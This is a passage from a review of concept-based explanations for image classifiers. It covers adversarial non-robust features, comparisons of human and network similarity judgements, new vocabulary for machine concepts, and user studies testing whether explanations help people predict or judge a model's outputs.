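Suppose the feature "white neck" has an average of 0.8 and a small change can lower it by 0.1. The feature is robust because its average stays positive, at 0.7. A faint pattern across the whole picture might have an average of 0.5, but if small changes to many pixels can lower it by 0.8, its average falls to −0.3 and the pattern points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features because the reward depends only on how well they predict.

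Ilyas and colleagues changed each training picture very slightly so that a trained network gave it a different label, then stored it under that label. A picture of a dog might look unchanged but carry the label "cat". To a person, all the labels in this collection look wrong, yet a new network trained on it classified the original, correctly labelled test pictures with good accuracy. The invisible changes must have contained information about cats that also holds for ordinary photographs of cats. The result held even when the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, so that the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong class.

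Later work has limited the claim. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples do not use such features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", weaknesses specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the invisible features are useful in ordinary supervised training but much less useful to networks trained in other ways. They may therefore be shortcuts for one kind of training rather than general facts about cats.

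The features may also be less alien than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of them are small patterns entangled with visible ones, such as a fragment of texture that makes sense only as part of a larger shape. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) mentions an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, the labels computers would give to most of the adversarial pictures. The paper also asks whether people would use these features in their own categories if they could see them.

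The original experiment alone is a problem for explanations, because it shows that a network can classify real photographs using evidence that no list of visible concepts contains. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that methods that make explanations look more sensible can hide features the model depends on, and that an explanation can be both faithful and meaningful to people only if the model's training allows it.

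### Which pictures belong together

These experiments test particular cues. A broader approach is to compare people's judgements of which things are alike with similarities computed from a network's activations. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) used 4.7 million judgements in which a person saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. The pictures showed 1,854 kinds of object. For 20 million sets of three pictures, the researchers multiplied the network VGG-16's activations for each pair, treated the pair with the largest product as the most similar, and counted the third picture as the odd one out.

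The researchers then looked for a small number of dimensions that could predict the choices, giving every picture a non-negative score on each. They needed 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two experts judged whether each dimension was mainly about meaning, such as food or technology, or about appearance, such as round or green. People's dimensions were mostly about meaning. The network had many more dimensions about appearance or a mixture of the two than people did, and so did the four other networks the researchers tried.

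Many of the network's dimensions looked familiar, and the usual tests supported this impression. Attribution maps highlighted sensible regions, and pictures that a generative model made to maximise a dimension fitted its name. But in a direct comparison with people, the overall correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.55, and even the best-matching dimensions reached only about 0.80. A dimension that seemed to stand for animals had low scores for many animals and high scores for some things that were not animals, so a name chosen from a dimension's highest-scoring pictures can be wrong for the rest. The network also sometimes made the same choice as people for different reasons.

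Studies that compare many networks give a more hopeful result. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision models and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. Raters who labelled a sample of 1,059 dimensions could find no clear meaning in 78 per cent of those that recurred least, but in only 4 per cent of those that recurred most. Of the dimensions that recurred most, 80 per cent were at least partly semantic. Models with more of the shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgements better. *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, which examined over 200,000 dimensions, likewise found some that recur in networks of very different design.

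In the comparison of 162 models, how often a dimension recurred across models was almost unrelated to how much it contributed to a model's own similarities (a correlation of 0.08). Networks tend to share the dimensions that people can name, but dimensions that nobody can name may matter just as much inside a given network. The overlap therefore does not show that networks mainly work with human concepts.

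*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a network's training data and objective greatly affected how well it matched human judgements, while its size and architecture made practically no difference. Networks represented animals and food much as people do, but not things connected with royalty or sport. This may be because networks learn mainly from appearance, whereas people group a crown with a throne because they know about kings and queens.

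### Teaching networks human similarities

If the training objective affects how closely a network's concepts match people's, researchers can change it. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, began with a large vision model and adjusted its similarities to fit human odd-one-out judgements. They used this "teacher" to generate similarity judgements for a large number of ImageNet image triplets, because collecting that many from people would have been too expensive. They then trained other models to reproduce the teacher's judgements, including their degree of certainty.

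They tested the models on new human judgements at three levels. The table shows how often the models picked the same odd one out as most people did, before and after this training. Guessing would give 33 per cent.

| Kind of comparison | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
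| At the boundary of a category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The gains were largest for very different categories. Before the training, one model placed lizards near some plants and fruits, which have similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but afterwards it placed them near other animals. A model can score above the agreement among people without being more humanlike than they are, because it is compared with the majority answer and individuals often differ from the majority.

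After the extra training, the models' uncertainty also became more like people's. For very different categories, its correlation with the time people took to answer rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5. Two multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as or slightly better than the better vision models without the extra training, but clearly worse than the vision models with it.

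Human-like similarities also often made models more accurate. With only one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of natural photographs that often mislead networks, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that a model can become more like people without losing performance, at least when examples are few or pictures are unfamiliar.

The table is weaker evidence that the trained models share people's concepts, because it counts only choices, and the earlier comparison with VGG-16 showed that a network can choose the same odd one out as people for a different reason. For example, a model that places lizards near other animals may still identify a lizard by its skin texture.

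### Must a good classifier think as people do?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds only mixed support in the research for the optimistic view that any system that performs a human task well must have learned human concepts. A network could correctly distinguish sweaters from shoes in a given set of pictures by using features that define the two, such as their shape. It could also succeed by using cues that people notice, such as shoelaces, or reliable cues that people ignore, such as a fine texture typical of sweaters. Or it could rely on an accident of the dataset, such as the background.

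In transfer learning, developers routinely adapt a trained network to a new task with little data, which would not work if the network's features were peculiar to the first dataset. But features that generalize need not match human concepts. Freiesleben regards TCAV as evidence that networks learn some human concepts, and adversarial examples as evidence that they also learn concepts people do not use. He speculates that the useful concepts people do not use probably far outnumber the ones they do.

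Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must respond to instances of the concept, and removing or changing it must take away the concept's role in the prediction. Much of the evidence for human concepts meets only the first condition. For instance, Network Dissection linked up to 37 units in one network to "airplane". In a follow-up by the same group, removing a unit reduced performance on the affected class by about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Freiesleben concludes that networks may well learn human concepts but probably do not keep them in single units.

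His conditions make the dispute easier to settle because they apply to one concept at a time, so a network may satisfy both for "striped" and neither for "red eye". The shared dimensions found in 2026 suggest that a network will satisfy the first condition for many broad categories, such as animals and food, but they aren't a test of the second.

### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines have different concepts, and conclude that people need new words. They picture human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets. Most research on explanation looks for concepts in the overlap. They expect that even there a machine's concept of "sentiment" or "safety" will differ from the human one, and that a familiar name hides the difference. An unfamiliar name would remind researchers that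 they still have to find out what the concept means.

Hewitt and colleagues' best example of a machine concept that people can learn comes from chess. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. This shows that people can learn a machine concept that is new to them. It is weaker evidence that ordinary users could do the same, since top grandmasters already know so much chess that they had the least to learn. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a new word works only if the learner is able to grasp the concept.

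They also answer several rival views. One is that the gap will close as models grow. They reply that it may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but that machines that surpass people will widen it again. Another is that existing words are enough, because any concept can be described at length. They agree that such descriptions are possible, but compare using them to describing a house each time instead of saying "house". People can also combine a short word with others, as in "courthouse", which is hard to do with a paragraph.

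To test the idea, the researchers added new words to a language model. They trained only the list of numbers representing each word and left the rest of the model unchanged. One word stood for what the model rates as a good answer. When asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this sense, the model gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when asked for the opposite. This modest difference shows that the word influences the model, but not that people understand the word.

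Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went further and asked the model to describe its new words. They tested the descriptions by putting them into prompts in place of the words and measuring whether they had the same effect, and some did. They also found "machine-only synonyms", ordinary words that seem unrelated to the concept but affect the model in much the same way. So even a plain English description may affect the model through a meaning that an English reader would not find in it.

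### Faithful or familiar

Designers of explanations may therefore have to choose between terms that describe the network accurately and terms the reader knows. Suppose a grebe logit is the sum of two independent scores with equal variance, one for a white neck and one for a faint, unnamed feather pattern. The closest named concept, "ripples", is unrelated to the neck and has a correlation of 0.7 with the pattern, so it can account for 0.7², or 49 per cent, of the pattern score's variance. A weighted sum of "white neck" and "ripples" then explains at most (1 + 0.49) / 2, or about 75 per cent, of the logit's variance.

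The designer can report the missing 25 per cent as unexplained, as some concept discovery methods do. This is honest, but the unexplained part may contain the reason for the mistake a user is investigating. She could instead include the rest of the pattern in the score for "ripples". The explanation would then predict the logit exactly, but the name would be wrong, as happens with leakage in concept bottleneck models. Giving the pattern its own name avoids both problems if readers are willing and able to learn what it refers to.

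The remaining option is to train a network that does not use the pattern. Ilyas and colleagues did something similar by removing the invisible features from their training pictures. The resulting networks were more robust but less accurate on ordinary pictures. Whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on the pattern. If it is a real property of grebes that people have overlooked, it might be worth adding to a field guide. If it comes from the camera that took most of the grebe photographs, the network is better without it.

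## What people learn from the explanations

An explanation, such as a new name for a feather pattern, helps only if people can learn what it means. To find out what people learn, researchers give them a task, show an explanation to some of them and compare the results. The tasks range from guessing a network's next answer to diagnosing skin disease, and the findings vary widely too.

### Predicting the network

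Simulatability is how well someone who has seen a model's explanations can predict its output on new inputs. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured it for six attribution methods, using data from 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the network's predictions and, in most groups, attribution maps, then predicted the network's output for seven new pictures. The new pictures came without maps. If they had included them, a method that only encoded the predicted class would have produced perfect scores without teaching people anything about the network.

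One comparison group saw no maps. Another saw maps of the eye-catching parts of each picture, computed without the network, to control for the possibility that people simply pay more attention when they have something extra to look at.

There were three tasks, with about 240 people in each after checks on their answers:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The network relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
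- **Leaves.** The network told apart two plant families that have no obvious difference in shape.
- **Foxes.** An ordinary ImageNet network had to distinguish red foxes from kit foxes, which it often confuses.

For the huskies and the foxes, half of the predictions were wrong, so people could not succeed by naming the animal themselves.

The score, called utility, is people's accuracy with explanations divided by their accuracy without them. With Grad-CAM, people correctly predicted the husky network's output 82.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 61.6 per cent without it, which gives a utility of 1.34. Fel and colleagues later ran the same test on two concept discovery methods, ACE and their own CRAFT.

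| What people saw | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps that ignore the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and their maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

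CRAFT's result on the huskies is the best evidence so far that people can learn something true about a classifier from concept-based explanations. Its users correctly predicted the network's output 94 per cent of the time. But on the leaves CRAFT was barely ahead of the plain gradient, and on the foxes none of the explanations helped. For the foxes, CRAFT's users were right 52 per cent of the time and ACE's 47 per cent, both close to chance, while people without explanations were right 60 per cent of the time.

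The figures for the baseline and the attribution methods are the same in both papers, so the concept groups seem to have been compared with people from the earlier experiment. Some of the difference could come from who took part.

### What went wrong with the foxes

Colin and colleagues found that neither the faithfulness of the maps nor their complexity explained why they failed on the foxes. They measured faithfulness with a deletion test, and the methods that scored best were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. Because deletion tests are unreliable, this is poor evidence that faithful explanations are less useful, but it does suggest that a developer can't use such a score to predict whether people will benefit.

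The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Colin and colleagues concluded that the maps failed because they show where the evidence is but not what it is.

That explanation seems incomplete, because CRAFT was designed to supply the "what" and still did no better than the maps. Perhaps its concepts for the two foxes also looked too much alike, or the network's mistakes depend on something that a few example pictures can't show. The three tasks differ in too many ways to tell from the data.

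Fel and colleagues also tested whether CRAFT's concepts make sense to people. They showed participants five crops, one of which came from a different concept. The 36 machine-learning experts found the odd one out 70 per cent of the time and the 37 lay people did so 61 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. When the crops came from CRAFT's more specific sub-concepts, the figures rose to 75 per cent for experts and 67 per cent for lay people. This task is much easier than prediction, because someone can pass by noticing that four crops show fur, without learning how fur affects the label.

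### Deciding whether a label is right

Most users of a classifier have a more practical question, which is whether to accept its label. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to make this decision. Participants saw a picture with the network's label and confidence, then accepted or rejected the label. Some also saw an attribution map. Others saw the three training pictures of the predicted class whose network activations were most similar to those of the new picture. As a control, one group saw maps from a program that finds the main object in a picture without using the classifier.

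The pictures came from ImageNet or a collection of 120 dog breeds. A third had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial examples, whose labels were also wrong.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct answers, ImageNet | Correct answers, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation, another attribution method | 73.9% | 56.7% |
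| Map of the main object, ignoring the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM helped people no more than a map that contained no information about the classifier. Showing them similar pictures helped more. If the network calls a bird a lorikeet, for example, three photographs of lorikeets let the viewer see that the bird's colours don't match. On the dog images, people did worse with similar pictures or one kind of map than with no explanation. The nearest examples often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, which a lay person could easily take as confirmation of the label. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so rejecting every label would have scored about 67 per cent, more than any group scored on the dog images.

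Such a mixture is unusual, so Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for ordinary photographs in their natural proportions. They compared people with a program that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence is high enough. On ImageNet, the program was right 80.8 per cent of the time, people who saw only the confidence were right 84.8 per cent of the time, and people with the best maps 88.8 per cent. About half of the gain therefore came from adding a person without any explanation. On the dogs, people with maps did worse than the program (76.5 per cent against 81.1), and only those shown similar pictures did better, at 82.9 per cent.

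Eleven machine learning researchers showed the same pattern on ImageNet. The six who saw similar pictures scored 76.7 per cent, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps scored 68.0 per cent. The groups are too small to prove much, but the result doesn't suggest that training in the field makes the maps more useful.

### Believing the wrong label

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) extended this kind of test to networks with built-in explanations. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each. They tested Grad-CAM and three such networks: BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches and shows it as a map; ProtoPNet, which points to similar parts of training pictures; and ProtoTree, which arranges such parts in a decision tree. They left out the class names so that people had to rely on the explanation.

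In the first task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. In the second, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the class they thought was right. The table gives the results for bird photographs.

| Method | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Picked the right class when the network was correct |
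|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and say that explanations create trust. Their design can't quite show that, because nobody judged the predictions without an explanation. With the class names hidden, people in that condition would have had no basis for judging, but they might still have said "correct" most of the time. The small gap between the first two columns is better evidence, because it shows that the explanations did little to help people tell right predictions from wrong ones, whatever made people believe them.

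In the second task, when the network was wrong, Grad-CAM users found the true class 26.4 per cent of the time, no better than guessing among the four classes. When asked instead which class the network had chosen, they were right 53.6 per cent of the time. The maps helped users identify the network's choice but not judge whether it was correct.

People's ratings of how similar parts were did not match the similarity scores from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The correlation between ratings and scores was 0.06 for ProtoTree, and there was no reliable relation for ProtoPNet either.

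*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the answers in *HIVE* are unreliable because people had to grade vague qualities on a fine scale. It also points out that *HIVE* sorted ProtoPNet's parts by class and hid their scores, although the network compares all the parts and uses the scores to decide. Participants therefore judged a simplified version of the explanation. But the full explanation for one bird has ten pairs of parts with maps, scores and weights, and it seems unlikely that lay people would have done better with that.

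### Finding a bias

A developer may want to know what a network relies on in general, rather than for a single label. To check people's answers, researchers need a network for which they already know this. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, built one using pictures of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. The legs point inwards in one animal and outwards in the other. The researchers also made colour and block shape differ between the animals in the training pictures, while background and posture were unrelated to the class.

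They then changed one attribute at a time to see what the network had learned. Moving the legs flipped 41.7 per cent of its predictions, changing the colour flipped 7.1 per cent, and changing the block shape flipped 3.9 per cent. Changing the background flipped 2.6 per cent, but in no consistent direction.

Each of 240 participants saw one of three displays:

1. Fifty pictures in five columns, sorted by the network's output from "very certain for Peeky" to "very certain for Stretchy". This was the baseline, and it explained nothing.
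2. Rows of counterfactual pictures, in which an animal changes gradually so as to raise or lower the network's output.
3. Five concepts found by factorising the network's activations, much as CRAFT does. Each appeared as a row of pictures with the matching region highlighted.

Participants then said whether each attribute was relevant to the network. The researchers excluded those who had copied answers or misunderstood the task, which left 192.

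| Attribute | Relevant? | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | no | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | no | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

On every attribute, the concept group scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the concepts misled people. About four fifths of the group thought the background mattered, and fewer than half thought the legs did.

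Participants' written answers show that many expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and every time. One participant reasoned that if the legs had mattered, the system would have marked only the legs, but it always marked at least the whole animal. Another could not tell whether a highlighted animal stood for colour, shape or rotation. The concepts had no names, so people had to infer them from the highlighted regions. As with attribution methods, they could see which part of the image mattered but not which feature of it.

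The explanations themselves may also have been poor. The five concepts correlated only weakly with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34), even though the researchers had chosen the best five out of ten. Even someone who understood them perfectly would have learned little about the decision. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this method on this network, but weaker evidence against concepts in general. It also helps to explain why CRAFT succeeded with the huskies, where the bias lay in the background, separate from the animal, and people could recognize a patch of snow without being given a name for it.

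The counterfactuals were not significantly better than the sorted pictures overall. They helped people discover the role of colour, but they also changed the background very slightly. Some participants noticed this and concluded that the background mattered.

Sixt and colleagues asked about attributes because people in their pilot studies called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Answers about whether to deploy a model therefore reflect both what people have learned about it and how much they mind its bias.

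### Working with a concept model

Koh and colleagues had only simulated corrections to concept bottleneck models, using the dataset's labels. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues let people make the corrections.

Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten photographs that showed either melanoma or a harmless growth. As a second opinion, they saw the diagnosis of a bottleneck model with 22 clinical concepts, and they could adjust each concept with a slider. Seven of the twelve participants did so. Their corrections generally brought the concepts closer to their true values, but the model's diagnoses did not improve. Only 14 of 93 adjustments changed the diagnosis, probably because the model gave little weight to the concepts participants chose to correct, though leakage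 could have the same effect.

The doctors were right in 78.6 per cent of cases when they had used the sliders and in 78.0 per cent when they had not. No group worked without the model, so the experiment cannot show whether the model helped them.

The study by Furby and colleagues contains a sign of misplaced trust. The model was right on seven of the ten photographs, but the doctors agreed with its first diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, so in at least 9 of the 120 judgements a doctor agreed with a wrong diagnosis. Some of those doctors may have made the same mistake without the model's influence. Agreement was lower in the cases where doctors moved a slider (65.6 per cent, against 81.8 per cent in the others), which the researchers interpret as better-judged trust. But doctors probably moved a slider when they already suspected an error, so the sliders may not have caused the difference.

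The second experiment was larger and had proper control groups. In it, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that recognised the cards and recommended a move. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand. Half of the players had an accurate model and half a less accurate one. Within each half, some saw only the recommended move, some also saw the concepts, and some could change them.

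| | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct moves with recommendations only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Correct moves with concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Seeing the concepts made people agree with the model more often and play better. The gain in accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.042, one-sided). Each group had about 13 people and the study ran several such tests, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

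Being able to change the concepts also increased agreement with the model but did not significantly improve accuracy. Part of the increase comes from how Furby and colleagues measured agreement. Moving a slider can change the model's recommendation, and they counted a player as agreeing if the move matched any recommendation, before or after the change. A player who adjusts the concepts until the model recommends the move she already wanted therefore counts as agreeing with it, even though she learns very little.

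The accurate model chose the right move 98.9 per cent of the time on its own test pictures. Players who saw its concepts would probably have done even better by always following its choice. The sliders seemed more useful with the less accurate model, where players who used them made the right move 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 75.7 per cent for those who didn't. But players chose whether to use the sliders, and better players may have been more inclined to.

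### Judging concept pictures

If all the example pictures for a concept show the same background, the network may be using the background. Two experiments tested whether people draw this conclusion. Both used a simulated system that labels people near railway tracks as in danger or not. Its explanations consist of five pictures that supposedly activate it in a similar way. Participants rated the system's performance on a scale from 0 to 100.

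In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), 33 people each rated 60 such explanations. The table shows the average ratings for pictures such as one of a person walking on the tracks.

| What the five pictures show | Rating |
|---|---|
| People walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
| People doing various things on the tracks | 54.8 |
| People standing on the tracks | 56.6 |
| People walking in various places | 39.9 |
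| People with similar clothes | 31.9 |

The system in the second row has learned "on the tracks", regardless of what the person is doing, so it will recognise danger in more situations. Müller had expected people to rate it as highly as the exact match, but they rated it lower, and no better than a system that consistently got the action wrong.

People may have been right to want the action represented, since walking towards a train and standing in front of one are different dangers. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) therefore added a feature that clearly should not matter. Their 59 participants saw pictures in which the person's distance from the tracks, direction, action and background each either always matched the original or varied.

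| Feature | Rating if always the same | Rating if varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

On average, people did not mark the system down for repeating the background, although a careful judge would have. Forty rated the two kinds of explanation within five points of each other, 14 preferred the same background, and only 5 preferred a varied one. The instructions had warned them that pictures can be too similar and that such a system might fail elsewhere. When the distance varied, people even gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same, which rewards a system for getting the important feature wrong and the unimportant one right.

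Müller and Klausing suggest that people replaced the hard question of what the system uses with the easier question of what matters for danger, and ignored the background because it does not matter for danger.

This is plausible, but the ratings can't confirm it. Nobody asked participants whether the system used the background, so some may have noticed the repetition and not minded. The ratings also depended heavily on whether people agreed with the system's decision. In the 2025 experiment, an exact match earned about 90 points when they agreed and 30 to 40 when they didn't. Because the system was simulated, there was no network for people to be right or wrong about, so the experiments show what people rate highly in an explanation but not what they can learn from one.

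### Liking, understanding and performing

People like having explanations. Those in the *HIVE* studies barely helped participants tell right predictions from wrong ones. Yet at the end, participants said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 per cent more accurate when little was at stake, as in naming birds, and 10.9 per cent more accurate for self-driving cars.

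Participants also had only a limited sense of how well they understood the method. They rated their understanding at 3.7 out of 5 after the introduction and 3.8 after the task, then lowered it to 3.5 after seeing their scores.

Researchers who study real users also often measure preference. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) studied people who use Merlin, a phone app with over a million downloads that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. This setting is far more realistic than an online quiz, and the users care about the answer. But the explanations they were shown were mock-ups. A designer can learn from users' reactions to a mock-up which form of explanation they would welcome, but not whether it would teach them anything true about the app.

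The three measures differ because they depend on different things. Someone can like an explanation after comparing it only with what they know about the world. The railway experiments suggest that people largely judge explanations this way.

To understand the network, people also have to work out from a few examples a rule that will hold for new ones. This was easy in the husky task, where the rule fits in one word. With Peeky and Stretchy, the network only tended to rely on colour. Many participants took one blue Stretchy as proof that colour was irrelevant, and most of them missed the bias.

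Performing well at the task depends on knowledge that no explanation of the network contains. If a user knows exactly how a classifier names grebes but cannot recognise a grebe herself, she can predict its every answer but cannot tell which answers are wrong, so her accuracy will be the same as the classifier's. Conversely, Nguyen and colleagues' similar pictures helped people by showing them what a lorikeet looks like, so people improved at the task without necessarily learning how the network decides.

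Explanations can help most when the person has knowledge the network lacks. People recognise many of the objects in ImageNet, so they can overrule a wrong label. Most people can't do this with dog breeds, and an explanation then gives them one more reason to accept the network's label.

### Language models as participants

Experiments with people are slow, and each covers only a few methods. *ConSim* (2025) replaces the participants with a language model, an approach known as automated simulatability. This approach has so far been used mainly for text classifiers. The language model receives a description of the task, some example texts with the classifier's predictions, and the explanations. It then predicts how the classifier will label new texts. If it predicts better with the explanations than without them, the explanations are assumed to contain useful information.

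In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with more datasets and language models. The ranking of methods stayed broadly the same, with sparse autoencoders near the top and PCA near the bottom. They also found that the language model can largely bypass the explanations.

A simulator that can see the class names can do the task itself, for example by judging whether a film review is positive or negative instead of predicting how the classifier will label it. The researchers balanced the test so that the classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 50 per cent. Given the task description and class names, but no examples or explanations, their simulators scored over 70 per cent on several datasets. A simulator can only score that high by reproducing at least 40 per cent of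 the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts are difficult for both.

Explanations can add only a little to the language models' predictions. Three of the four models predicted slightly better with explanations, while the fourth, the older Llama 3.1, predicted worse. In one test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against that class. Both methods scored 71.2 per cent. Telling the language model to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse.

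*ConSim* tries to prevent this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so the language model has to work out what each label stands for from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with a deliberately empty method whose only concept for each class is the class name, so it explains "surgeon" with "surgeon". This method beat every real one because its explanations revealed which profession each label stood for. Hiding the names in the explanations too would not help much, since a synonym reveals just as much.

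Colin and colleagues had left explanations out of the test phase so that the explanations could not reveal the answer. The language models saw no explanations during the test either, but the meaning of the labels still leaked, because the models could infer it earlier from the learning examples.

Explanations made the clearest difference when the task was hard, such as telling annoyance from anger in short comments. Fewer tasks would be hard for a more capable language model, so replacing these fairly small simulators with stronger ones could make the shortcut a bigger problem. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the classifier's mistakes, using several language models, and always including the empty method for comparison. If an explanation method does no better than the empty one, the simulator may have learned only the class names from it.
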